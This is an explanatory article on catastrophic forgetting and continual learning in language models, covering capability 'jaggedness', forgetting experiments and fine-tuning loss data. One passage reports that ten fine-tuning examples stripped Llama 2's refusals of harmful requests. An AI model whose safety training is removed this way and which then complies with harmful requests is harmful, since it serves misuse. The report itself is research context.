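# Catastrophic forgetting and specialization in AI models that keep learning: smoother abilities or new unevenness?

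## What is an uneven capability profile, and what would learning on the job change?

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI model from experience it gathers after its release. People learn this way at work. A new employee is slow in the first month and much better by the sixth. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly don't learn this way. Their developers finish training them and then give every customer the same model.

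AI models are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. Many researchers think this is partly because the models can't learn on the job. Learning on the job may not remove these odd weaknesses as those researchers expect, because new training can damage a neural network's existing abilities, and a model that learns from one workplace mostly practices the tasks done there.

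Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave clear examples of this unevenness in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The leading models of autumn 2024 scored around 50% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions whose answers can't be found with a search engine, but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner guessed that her three-year-old would be able to do the line task within a year or so. She also described a small office shop that Anthropic let its model Claude run. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, which is impressive, but it hesitated when someone offered it $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

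A model's capability profile is its scores across a set of abilities. Jaggedness is the unevenness of that profile relative to the human pattern, meaning that the model scores high or low where a person would not.

### The consultants and the frontier

The word "jagged" comes from a study of management consultants first circulated in 2023. The peer-reviewed version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), covers 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

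About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 small tasks. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and human graders scored their answers roughly 30% higher. The other half had to solve a business problem by analysing figures and reading interviews. Without AI, 84% of them reached the right answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the introduction to prompting. The answers from both AI groups still scored higher for coherence, which made the wrong ones more persuasive.

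Both kinds of work were familiar to consultants and about equally difficult for them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore described a "jagged technological frontier", where some tasks are within the AI's abilities and others that look no harder to a person are outside them. The experiment provides less evidence about the shape of that frontier, because it measured people working with a model rather than the model alone, and because the team chose the business problem after tests showed that GPT-4 could not handle it without human guidance.

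### Putting a number on jaggedness

For some years "jagged" remained a description without a unit. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed one. The calculation starts from the trouble that raw scores on different tests do not compare: 13 points in a mathematics competition and 41% on visual puzzles are on different scales. So for each ability one takes the model's score *x*, subtracts the human average *μ*, and divides by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average:

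z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 means the model scores one standard deviation above the human average, and a z of −1 means it scores one below. Models can be so far beyond people at some tasks that a single score would outweigh all the others, so Morris and colleagues clip z at a limit, for instance 3. Anything above 3 then counts as 3, and anything below −3 counts as −3.

The jaggedness index *J* is then the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all *N* abilities, where *z̄* is their mean:

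J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

A model's index is zero whether it is equally far above people at everything or equally far below them. The index measures how even the model's abilities are, so one also needs the mean to know how good the model is.

Morris and colleagues do the calculation for two successive Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with a top score of 15, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

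| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its z | Gemini 3 Pro | Its z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Mean z | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is stronger than its predecessor, and its abilities are more even. It improved far more at the puzzles, where its predecessor was below the human average, than at mathematics, where there was little room left to improve.

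The paper offers 1.50 and 0.91 only to illustrate the method, not as measurements of these models. With two tests, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores, so a different pair of tests could give almost any value. The baselines also come from different groups, with people the paper treats as experts for mathematics and people in general for the puzzles. Even a model with full marks on both tests would have z-scores of about 2.50 and 1.57, and so an index of about 0.47 rather than zero, purely because people's scores are closer to the ceiling on one test than on the other.

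The clipping can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding unevenness. If a model is four standard deviations above people in one ability and nine in another, both count as 3, and the profile looks perfectly smooth on the index. So when the index falls from one model to the next, the weak abilities may have caught up or the strong ones may have hit the limit, and one has to look at the profile to know which.

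A capability profile also depends a good deal on which abilities it includes. Morris and colleagues consider taking them from psychology, whose leading theories divide human cognition into about ten to twenty broad abilities, or from catalogues of working skills, one of which has about 14,000 entries. They also consider using the tasks for which customers actually use AI. A list from psychology is short and stable but may be a poor guide to whether the model can do a job. Working skills are closer to what an employer cares about, but a list of them is either unmanageably long or somewhat arbitrary.

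Morris and colleagues use an aggregate of many people as their human baseline because individuals are uneven too. An accountant who cannot draw, scored by the same formula, would get an index well above zero. The baseline is a pattern of abilities that probably no individual has. This matters for models that learn at work, since a model whose abilities came to match an accountant's perfectly would still count as jagged.

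The paper also suggests, without testing the idea, that some kinds of training may make a profile more jagged. Its examples are supervised fine-tuning, in which a finished model trains further by imitating given answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. Either can improve a model at one particular kind of task. Both are also obvious ways a model could learn on the job.

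### Weights, context and notes

A neural network consists of a great many simple units connected to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, the weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful output. Everything the model knows from training is stored in its weights. The developer freezes the weights when it releases the model, so a user who tells a chatbot that it did a good job does not change them.

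Chatbots seem to remember their users, but by other means. One is the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once, including the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. Models learn quickly from this text. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that this in-context learning resembles human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". He estimated that a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read.

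The other means is a written record. The software around the model saves notes in a database or a file and puts them back into the context window when they seem relevant. Transformer compares this to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that however good the note-taking becomes, everything that persists is outside the weights, and the model itself does not change. The same essay allows that this may be enough, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

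People often use "continual learning" loosely for all of these. From here on, it means only updates to the weights unless otherwise noted.

Stored notes and weight updates affect a capability profile very differently. A note about how one client likes its reports leaves the network unchanged, and any harm it does ends when the note is removed. As an example of such harm, *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a model, Kimi K2.5, that kept bringing up a stored remark about an apple where it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored the remark. A weight update changes the network itself, so its effects carry into every later task. Because the same weights serve many abilities, a change that helps with the client's reports may hurt an unrelated ability. In severe cases, called catastrophic forgetting, a network sharply loses earlier abilities as it trains on new material.

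### Why people blame the gaps on a lack of practice

In a June 2025 essay that many others have since taken as their starting point, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for the Dwarkesh Podcast, called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem". He estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small language model tools to help produce his show. They rewrote transcripts, picked out clips and drafted passages of essays, all short text tasks that ought to suit a language model perfectly. He rated the tools five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things over many months, and he had no way to help a model improve in the same way.

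Patel illustrates this with a saxophone lesson. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that each pupil gets one attempt, after which the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong for the next pupil to read. However good the instructions become, nobody will learn to play from them. Patel thinks that refining a prompt is like teaching this way. He grants that models do improve within a session. After he had rewritten a few bad paragraphs himself, the model's suggestions for the next one got better, but that understanding was lost when the session ended. Summaries only partly helped. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would condense a long session into notes and then undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the notes left out the reason for the change.

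In *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant experiment, calls the failure to learn new tasks permanently "a major source of jaggedness". He also describes memory as a weak spot that had barely improved while mathematics and reasoning improved rapidly.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that something other than the lack of on-the-job learning was holding the models back at most useful tasks. He thought the models of mid-2025 failed at software engineering because they were poor at acting on their own or got confused, not because they lacked six months' experience in the job. Ordinary fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably fix their failures at the podcast chores, he thought, but nobody had yet made that into an easy product. He also doubted that human learning was fundamentally different, because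 he thought people notice whether something went well and then update, much as reinforcement learning does. In his view, the models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed far more examples, but they were improving on both.

Toner's talk includes an example that fits Patel's account better. A colleague of hers manages grant money at Georgetown. The job requires knowing how to use several awkward web portals, which guidance documents are out of date, and whom to call for an exception. Little of this knowledge exists in a form that anyone could paste into a context window. Six months in that office would presumably help a model a lot with this work, but it is harder to see why it would help the model count how often two lines cross.

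### Who expects it soon

Forecasts differ by years, partly because forecasters are not predicting quite the same thing. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that his own even-odds date was the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to be speeding up AI research by then.

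Amodei has been more optimistic about solving continual learning, and less convinced that it matters. In July 2025 he told the Big Technology Podcast (2025) that there was "maybe some evidence" that it would be easier than it looks, as reasoning had been. He said models could have a very large effect on the economy even without it, just as ten million Nobel laureates who could not read a new textbook would still make many discoveries. By February 2026 he saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two, but one of the routes he mentioned was a longer context window, which would leave the model's weights unchanged. He pointed to programming, where a model can read the whole codebase at the start of a job and few customers complain that it has not spent a year at the company. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the work is already written down in one place.

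Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the outlet that a real solution would require a system to gather its own training data from what it encounters, work out what problem it faces, and learn new material without overwriting the old. He did not think anyone had demonstrated this.

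Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the problem is important but draws a bolder conclusion. In a November 2025 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated that AI that learns as people do is five to twenty years away. He also questioned the aim of building a model that can do everything on the day of its release, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). "A human being is not an AGI," The Decoder quotes him as saying. People lack enormous amounts of knowledge and make up for it by learning. He imagines something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who is eager to start and learns the trade at work.

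Learning on the job could make a model's abilities more even or less even. If the gaps in its abilities come from a lack of practice, a model that can practise should fill them as it meets them. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but concede that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome every relative weakness. Alternatively, a model may specialize, getting better at the tasks its workplace gives it and at little else, and it may lose other abilities in the process. At present one profile per model is enough, since every customer has the same weights. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, notes that many training and alignment methods also assume a single static model. If models do specialize, a bank's copy and a hospital's copy of one model would have different strengths and weaknesses a year after release, and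 neither would match the profile the developer tested.

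## Why does learning something new damage what a network already knew?

Researchers call the damage that new training does through shared weights interference, and catastrophic forgetting is interference at its worst.

### The addition experiments

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research on the problem, describes a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that showed how severe forgetting could be. They trained a standard network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. Within five rounds, its score on the ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of them right.

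People also forget when they learn similar things one after another, but much more slowly than networks do. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn nonsense syllables paired with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn the same syllables with new adjectives. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar test, its memory of the first list collapsed, as memory of the sums had.

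Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in networks that studied items in sequence and then had to tell them apart from new ones. The networks rapidly forgot things they had learned well. Learning more did not reliably make them better at telling old items from new ones, and sometimes made them worse. French describes how this can happen in networks that treat an item as familiar if they can reproduce it. After enough training, such a network can reproduce almost anything, so it treats new items as familiar too.

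These early networks mostly started from random weights, which makes them a poor guide to language models. French reports that McRae and Hetherington eliminated catastrophic interference by first training a network on a random sample from a subject with a lot of regular structure. New items then resembled what the network had already learned and fitted in without much disruption. That is encouraging for a language model, which is trained on an enormous amount of text before it reaches any workplace. The hardest case, according to French, is a new item that looks very similar to an old one but needs a quite different answer. Workplaces have plenty of these, such as a common abbreviation that means something else at a particular company.

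### Stability and plasticity

Any system that learns has to take in new information without losing what it already knows, a problem called the stability-plasticity dilemma. A lookup table is stable because adding a row doesn't change the others, but it can't answer a question that isn't in it. A network can often answer such questions because it uses the same weights for many inputs, but this also means that changing those weights to learn something new can interfere with what it learned before.

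*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) gives a good example of the benefit of sharing. It describes a small network trained on simple statements about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. After 25 passes through the statements, the network's internal representations were almost random, with the oak grouped with the canary. After 200 passes it separated plants from animals, and after 500 it had sorted them into trees, flowers, birds and fish. If such a network is then taught only what kind of thing a sparrow is, while training on the other statements continues, it represents the sparrow much like the robin and the canary. It can then correctly apply what those two birds have in common to the sparrow, without having been trained on those facts about sparrows.

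The network could find these groups only because the training was slow and mixed. Each example changed the weights a little, so quirks of single examples tended to cancel out while shared patterns built up. McClelland and colleagues think the brain handles the dilemma with two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, then replays them repeatedly so that the neocortex can absorb them slowly among everything else. This would explain why people with hippocampal damage lose recent memories but keep very old ones.

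Animals may sometimes forget this way too. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They switched back to 40 no faster than they had made the earlier switch, as if they had completely forgotten the original interval. Rats that first learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

A network becomes more stable when each item uses fewer of the network's units, because the items then overlap less. French notes that this also makes the network worse at generalizing to new examples and at telling items apart. So a model that never forgot anything could still be a bad learner.

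### An example with two weights

Two weights are enough to show how the damage happens. Take a model that multiplies its inputs x₁ and x₂ by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results:

answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 1. The old task is to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), which the model already does, since 1 + 1 = 2. The new task is to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). The model answers 1, so it needs training.

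Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input which that weight multiplies. The second input in the new task is 0, so w₂ had no part in the error and never changes. All of the correction goes to w₁. If every step closes half of the remaining gap, which is a learning rate of 0.5, training runs like this:

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Answer on new task (target 3) | Answer on old task (target 2) |
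|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| End | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The model ends up perfect at the new task but outputs 4 instead of 2 on the old one. It has enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) solve both, with 3 − 1 = 2 on the old one. But w₂ doesn't affect the error on the new task, so training on that task alone leaves w₂ unchanged and stops at (3, 1). If training alternated between the two tasks, the growing error on the old one would push w₂ down, and the weights would settle at (3, −1). This is why mixing old examples into new training is a common remedy.

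Some new tasks do no harm. Suppose the new input is (1, −1) and the target is 2. The model initially outputs 0. Each training step raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount, so their sum stays at 2 and the output on the old task doesn't change. Training ends with weights (2, 0), which solve both tasks.

The damage depends on how much the new input overlaps with the old one. Multiplying the two inputs entry by entry and adding the results gives the overlap, which is 1 for (1, 1) and (1, 0) but 0 for (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each step changes the old answer by the product of the learning rate, the overlap, and the amount by which the new answer still falls short. In the first step of the harmful example, that is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1, so the old answer rises from 2 to 3.

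### The general rule

The same reasoning works for a network with billions of weights. Its loss on a task is a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step on the new task subtracts the new task's gradient, multiplied by the learning rate η, from the weights. If the step is small, a standard approximation (the Taylor expansion to second order) gives its effect on the old task's loss:

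change in L_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_newᵀ H_old g_new)

Here g_old and g_new are the two gradients, and the dot between them means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, as before. H_old is the curvature of the old loss, or how quickly its slopes change as the weights move.

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step also lowers the old loss. This improvement on the old task from learning the new one is called backward transfer. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the old loss rises. If they are at right angles, the gradient term is zero.

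A model that already solves the old task perfectly is at a minimum of the old loss. The slope g_old is zero there, so only the curvature term remains. A small weight change from new training can therefore only raise the old loss or leave it unchanged.

In the two-weight example, with half the squared error as the loss, the first step on the input (1, 0) has a curvature term of ½ × 0.25 × 4 = 0.5. This matches the loss on the old task after the step, when the old answer is 3 instead of 2. The gradient term is zero for this first step because the old task's loss has no slope at the start. After the step, the model no longer solves the old task, so the gradient term returns, and the two tasks' gradients oppose each other. The second step adds 0.5 through the gradient term and only 0.125 through the curvature term. With the input (1, −1), the weights move along the level floor of the valley,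 and both terms stay at zero.

A lower learning rate reduces the damage from each step, and the part caused by curvature shrinks with the square of the rate. A lower rate still doesn't protect the old task in this example, because enough small steps end at (3, 1) anyway.

How much damage a small step does in a real network depends on how steep the valley is. French describes "weight cliffs", where even a small move ruins earlier learning. His evidence is indirect because it comes from a study of learning time, not forgetting. Kolen and Pollack found that tiny changes to the starting weights of a five-unit network could greatly change how long it took to learn a simple problem.

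The rule also means that even a very gentle update can make a language model better at some old tasks and worse at others without changing its average performance much. Language models are trained on a vast mixture of tasks and don't master all of them. At the lowest point of the combined loss, the gradients of the separate tasks can be nonzero as long as they cancel out when weighted by each task's share of the mixture. A small new step that helps some old tasks through the gradient term must therefore hurt others by the same weighted total. Training never stops at exactly the lowest point, so this balance is only approximate.

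### Erased, or only out of reach?

A network that gives the wrong answer may still hold the right one. In that case, it is like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high. Every reading is wrong, but the scale still ranks everyone correctly, and resetting it fixes all the readings. If the spring has worn out, resetting won't help. A test score can't show which kind of fault a network has. The early experiments used a strict test that counted an item as forgotten unless every output of the network was within 0.5 of its target.

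A better test comes from psychology. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed measuring what is left of a memory by how quickly a person relearns it. French reports that when Hetherington and Seidenberg tried this on networks, many that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly. Later researchers found cases where networks had lost more of what they knew.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran a careful version of the relearning test. They invented 200,000 people with details such as a birthday, home town and employer, and trained a language model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and finally about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its training. Within 150 steps of this final stage, its accuracy on questions about the original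 people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

To test whether the facts were still there, the researchers took the model at various points in the new training, retrained it briefly on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's, so the model could answer correctly only if the facts had survived in its weights. Accuracy on the other half stayed near 100% during the first 150 steps of the new training and was still 96% at the end. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. The model kept the facts but lost what they call task alignment, the ability to use those facts to answer that kind of question.

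They found something similar with safety training. Ten examples designed to make Llama 2 completely obedient cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the birthday result that the original training survived, because ten refusals might be enough to teach refusing to a model that had never learned it.

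A better prompt can sometimes bring back an ability that fine-tuning seems to have erased. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argued that a language model infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning can bias this inference towards the tasks it was fine-tuned on. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their finding as a shift in implicit task inference that leaves the underlying abilities in place. Harmon and colleagues also observed a likely case, in which a model with extra training in programming may respond to "Who was the president of the US?" with an answer followed by code, sometimes with the answer buried inside the code. Showing the model a few worked examples first reduced the problem.

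In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism by which new facts can hide old ones. They also used invented biographies. They first trained a small language model on two groups of people, A and B, whose details, such as their cities, came from separate lists. Then they trained it on new people whose details all came from group B's lists. The model's recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. As training continued, that recall partly recovered, even though the training data no longer included group A, and then slowly declined.

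The explanation starts from the same overlap as in the two-weight example. Questions about home towns have similar wording, so the network represents them similarly, even when the people have no connection. At first, every new fact pushes the model towards group B's cities. This shifts the answers to all the old home-town questions together, like the scale that reads two kilos too high. Group B's cities replace group A's as the model's answers, but the differences between one person and another survive.

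The recovery depends on normalization, a standard part of language models that rescales the network's internal signals to a fixed size. When the shared push grows, it leaves less room for what is specific to each person. This doesn't hurt performance on the new people until the model has learned them individually. After that, the shared push obscures the new facts too, so training reverses it and the old facts come back. The slow decline afterwards happens because each new fact also disturbs the old ones in its own way, and these small disturbances add up.

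Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the shared shift from the small model's outputs, and the collapse disappeared. They then tried a similar correction on OLMo 2 1B, an openly released language model with about a billion weights. Removing the strongest single direction of change from each table of weights largely restored the old facts, but removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The correction also made the model lose some of the new facts, but it did more than undo the training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the corrected version remembered more old ones than the uncorrected version did at the same score on the new ones.

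With real products and their manufacturers instead of invented people, OLMo's old facts never recovered during training, although the correction still restored most of them. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's name hints at its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the shared push stays useful and training never reverses it. They studied only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts also differed in other ways. If they are right, a model learning facts from a workplace might not recover on its own, because those facts usually have this kind of structure. For example, a part number hints at a supplier, and a job title hints at a department.

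Recovering an ability through a prompt, relearning or a correction to the weights shows that the knowledge survived. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because someone might find a better prompt or correction later. Relearning is convincing only if the model is tested on items left out of the retraining, as in Zheng and colleagues' work. A hidden ability is as useless to a customer as an erased one until somebody repairs it, but the repair may take little work.

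### Why the losses are patchy

This mechanism gives reasons to expect patchy losses, whatever their size in current models. One reason is that most useful tasks need several skills and fail if one of them does. Suppose a model handles expense claims by reading the receipts, converting the currencies, adding up the amounts, checking them against the rules and writing a summary. If it does each step correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets about 90% of claims right. If further training reduces its accuracy at currency conversion to 80%, it gets only about 74% right, but it still writes letters as well as before. Someone who saw only its scores for whole tasks would notice a few odd drops and might not guess that they had a common cause.

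Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied this in a game simple enough that the right answer is known for every input. A board has five slots, and four records each add a number to one of them. A high total in slot 1 turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middle total leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for what kind of board comes next, and the network has to predict those odds. To predict them well, it must classify the slot 1 total correctly and remember what earlier boards did to the switch.

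Tsiokos took networks that computed all the totals exactly and trained them further on prediction alone. After a single update, the networks in three runs got every total right on only 13, 2 and 11 of 128 sample boards. The prediction only requires knowing whether the slot 1 total is high, low or middling, so the new training didn't require an exact total. When training kept correcting the totals as well as the predictions, the networks still got the totals right on nearly all of the 24,435 possible boards.

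A follow-up checked all 1,555 possible sequences of numbers in one slot. After one update at the normal learning rate, the three runs got 393, 5 and 518 right. At a tenth of that rate, they got 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553 right. When Tsiokos stopped the prediction error from changing the part of the network that computed totals, every answer stayed right for all 200 updates. So the prediction training clearly caused the loss. The much smaller damage at the lower learning rate also fits the curvature term. But the runs don't separate the effect of the step's size from the effects of its direction or of how narrowly the network had been getting its answers right, so they don't prove that interference was the mechanism.

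Other networks learned the game only by prediction and were never taught the totals. A simple classifier reading their internal signals could recover the slot 1 total on 97% to 98% of boards. For the other four slots, which didn't matter for the prediction, its success rate fell from 24–37% to 5–10% during training. A more powerful classifier still recovered about 38% of those totals, so some of the information probably remained in a less accessible form. In a different version of the game, where any slot could matter, all five totals became easy to recover. Training seems to have organized the networks around the information the task used, as one would expect from a model that specializes at work.

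Tsiokos uses "jagged competence" to mean a low average error alongside failures on particular inputs. This is unevenness within one task, not across many abilities. Three networks got 58, 328 and 87 boards wrong, and all but 40 of those boards had a slot 1 total right next to one of the two cut-offs between low, middling and high. Fewer than 4% of all boards are that close to a cut-off. A small error in the total changes the answer only when the total is near a cut-off.

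Misjudged totals explain only some of the errors, however. Tsiokos examined 42 sequences of boards on which networks trained for prediction went wrong. Of these, 20 coincided with a misjudged board and 3 with a fault in remembering the switch. The other 19 remained unexplained, even though the networks had only about 40,000 weights and the rules of the game were completely known.

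## Which abilities do language models lose when they are fine-tuned?

Many of the networks in those experiments were tiny, and researchers had chosen tasks that would make forgetting easy to see. Three recent studies measured the effects of further training on full-size language models, with 3 billion to 80 billion weights. The main losses they report range from a few percent to 33 percentage points. The studies agree more on which abilities decline, finding that models often keep their facts but get worse at answering in the form, language or detail that the user wanted.

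### Counting answers one at a time

Harmon and colleagues measure forgetting by tracking each test question separately before and after training. They think the obvious method, comparing overall scores, hides too much. If a model forgets one American president and learns another, its score stays the same, but a user who asks about the first one now gets a wrong answer. The researchers define forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right. The change in the overall score is backward transfer minus forgetting.

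Most of their tests are multiple choice, and a model that doesn't know an answer will sometimes guess it. A lucky guess before training followed by an unlucky one afterwards looks like forgetting. To correct for this, they assume that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the *k* options. There is then one lucky guess for every *k* − 1 wrong answers. If *a* is the share of questions the model gets right, the share it gets right by luck is (1 − a) / (k − 1), and the share that should go from right to wrong by chance alone is:

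chance forgetting = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Harmon and colleagues give the example of a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% because 10% of the questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way. Under their formula, the 20% of answers that were wrong before training imply that about 6.7% were right by luck. Multiplying that by the 30% that were wrong after training gives 2% that went from right to wrong by chance, which leaves 8% as real forgetting. They instead gave "about 6%" in October 2025, and the later conference version has the same figure. The error is in an illustration, so it does not necessarily affect their results.

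The formula subtracts the same amount from the gains, so both counts shrink and the difference between them normally stays the same. It subtracts too much if a model tends to repeat its guesses, because fewer answers then change by luck. As a check, the team also counted only answers on which repeated runs of a model agreed, and found much the same pattern.

### What three versions of one model lost and gained

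Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after further training, on about 100 sub-benchmarks, which are parts of larger public tests. The table shows three models built from the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion weights. A base model has only learned to continue text. The Instruct version learned to answer requests, which is called instruction tuning. The Coder version trained on a huge amount of additional code. The R1-Distill version learned to reason at length by imitating answers from R1, a reasoning model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each cell gives the percentage of questions lost, then the percentage gained, after the correction for guessing.

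| Category | Instruct | Coder | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 3.7 / 7.5 | 7.5 / 6.3 | 3.9 / 8.7 |
| Culture | 15.2 / 3.0 | 8.8 / 5.6 | 18.8 / 2.5 |
| Logic | 4.6 / 9.0 | 8.4 / 5.3 | 2.3 / 11.7 |
| Knowledge | 15.3 / 7.7 | 3.8 / 12.4 | 15.3 / 6.8 |
| Language | 8.6 / 8.3 | 7.4 / 7.8 | 6.9 / 10.2 |
| Liberal arts | 5.3 / 4.6 | 5.2 / 2.1 | 3.6 / 6.1 |
| Mathematics, mostly multiple choice | 4.5 / 15.9 | 7.8 / 3.4 | 1.8 / 22.1 |
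| Mathematics, written answers | 3.9 / 18.6 | 10.0 / 4.7 | 1.3 / 50.3 |
| Science and technology | 4.4 / 9.5 | 5.7 / 2.4 | 2.4 / 13.3 |
| All | 6.7 / 8.2 | 6.4 / 5.1 | 6.0 / 10.0 |

The Instruct and R1-Distill versions gained far more than they lost in mathematics and logic, but the reverse was true in culture and knowledge. Most of the models that began as base models show this pattern. The team thinks much of the gain is easier access to abilities the base model already had, since base models often need a carefully written prompt to show them.

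The losses in culture and knowledge are less alarming than they sound, because the tests are narrower than the category names. "Culture" has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes some general facts, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories. History, law, politics and religion are under liberal arts, where the Instruct version lost 5.3% and gained 4.6%. The team also grouped tests that showed similar trends, which probably makes the categories look more distinct than they would if the groups had been chosen in advance.

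The testing method may also explain part of the drop in culture scores. Base models saw worked examples before each question, while the instruction-tuned models generally did not. The Coder version, which is still a base model and also saw examples, lost only 8.8% on culture.

Training on code did little for other abilities. The Coder version lost more mathematics answers than it gained, and its only clear improvement was in the mixed "knowledge" category. In language, it lost 7.4% and gained 7.8%, so its average hardly moved even though about 15% of its answers changed. A smaller model that Alibaba had trained further on mathematics lost 12.9% overall and 20% in liberal arts.

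Larger models generally forgot less. After instruction tuning, the share of lost answers fell from 13.0% in the 3-billion-parameter Coder model to 8.4% in the 32-billion one, and from 8.5% to 6.7% in the ordinary Qwen models of those sizes. But the larger ordinary model forgot more than the smaller one in the two categories with the largest losses, culture (15.2% against 11.7%) and knowledge (15.3% against 6.8%). The paper also states that larger models gain more from instruction tuning, but in its tables the gains shrink from 10.5% to 8.2% in the ordinary models and hardly change in the Coder ones.

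An older study by Yun Luo and colleagues, first circulated in 2023, found the opposite effect of size. According to Harmon and colleagues, the study found that forgetting grew with size among models of 1 billion to 7 billion weights, and that scores on a broad knowledge test fell by around 10%. Larger models may forget more because they know more to begin with.

In the R1-Distill results, training appears to have made the model's abilities more even if written mathematics is included, but less even if it is excluded. Written mathematics was by far the base model's weakest category, with a corrected score of 18.7%, while the sports and film tasks were among its strongest, at 78.9%. After training, the model scored 67.7% on written mathematics, and sports and films had become its weakest category, at 55.4%. The standard deviation across all nine categories fell from 18.2 to 13.0 points, but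 without written mathematics it rose from 7.2 to 13.4. This is only a rough check on evenness and not the jaggedness index, because the scores are not measured against people's.

### Losses in behaviour

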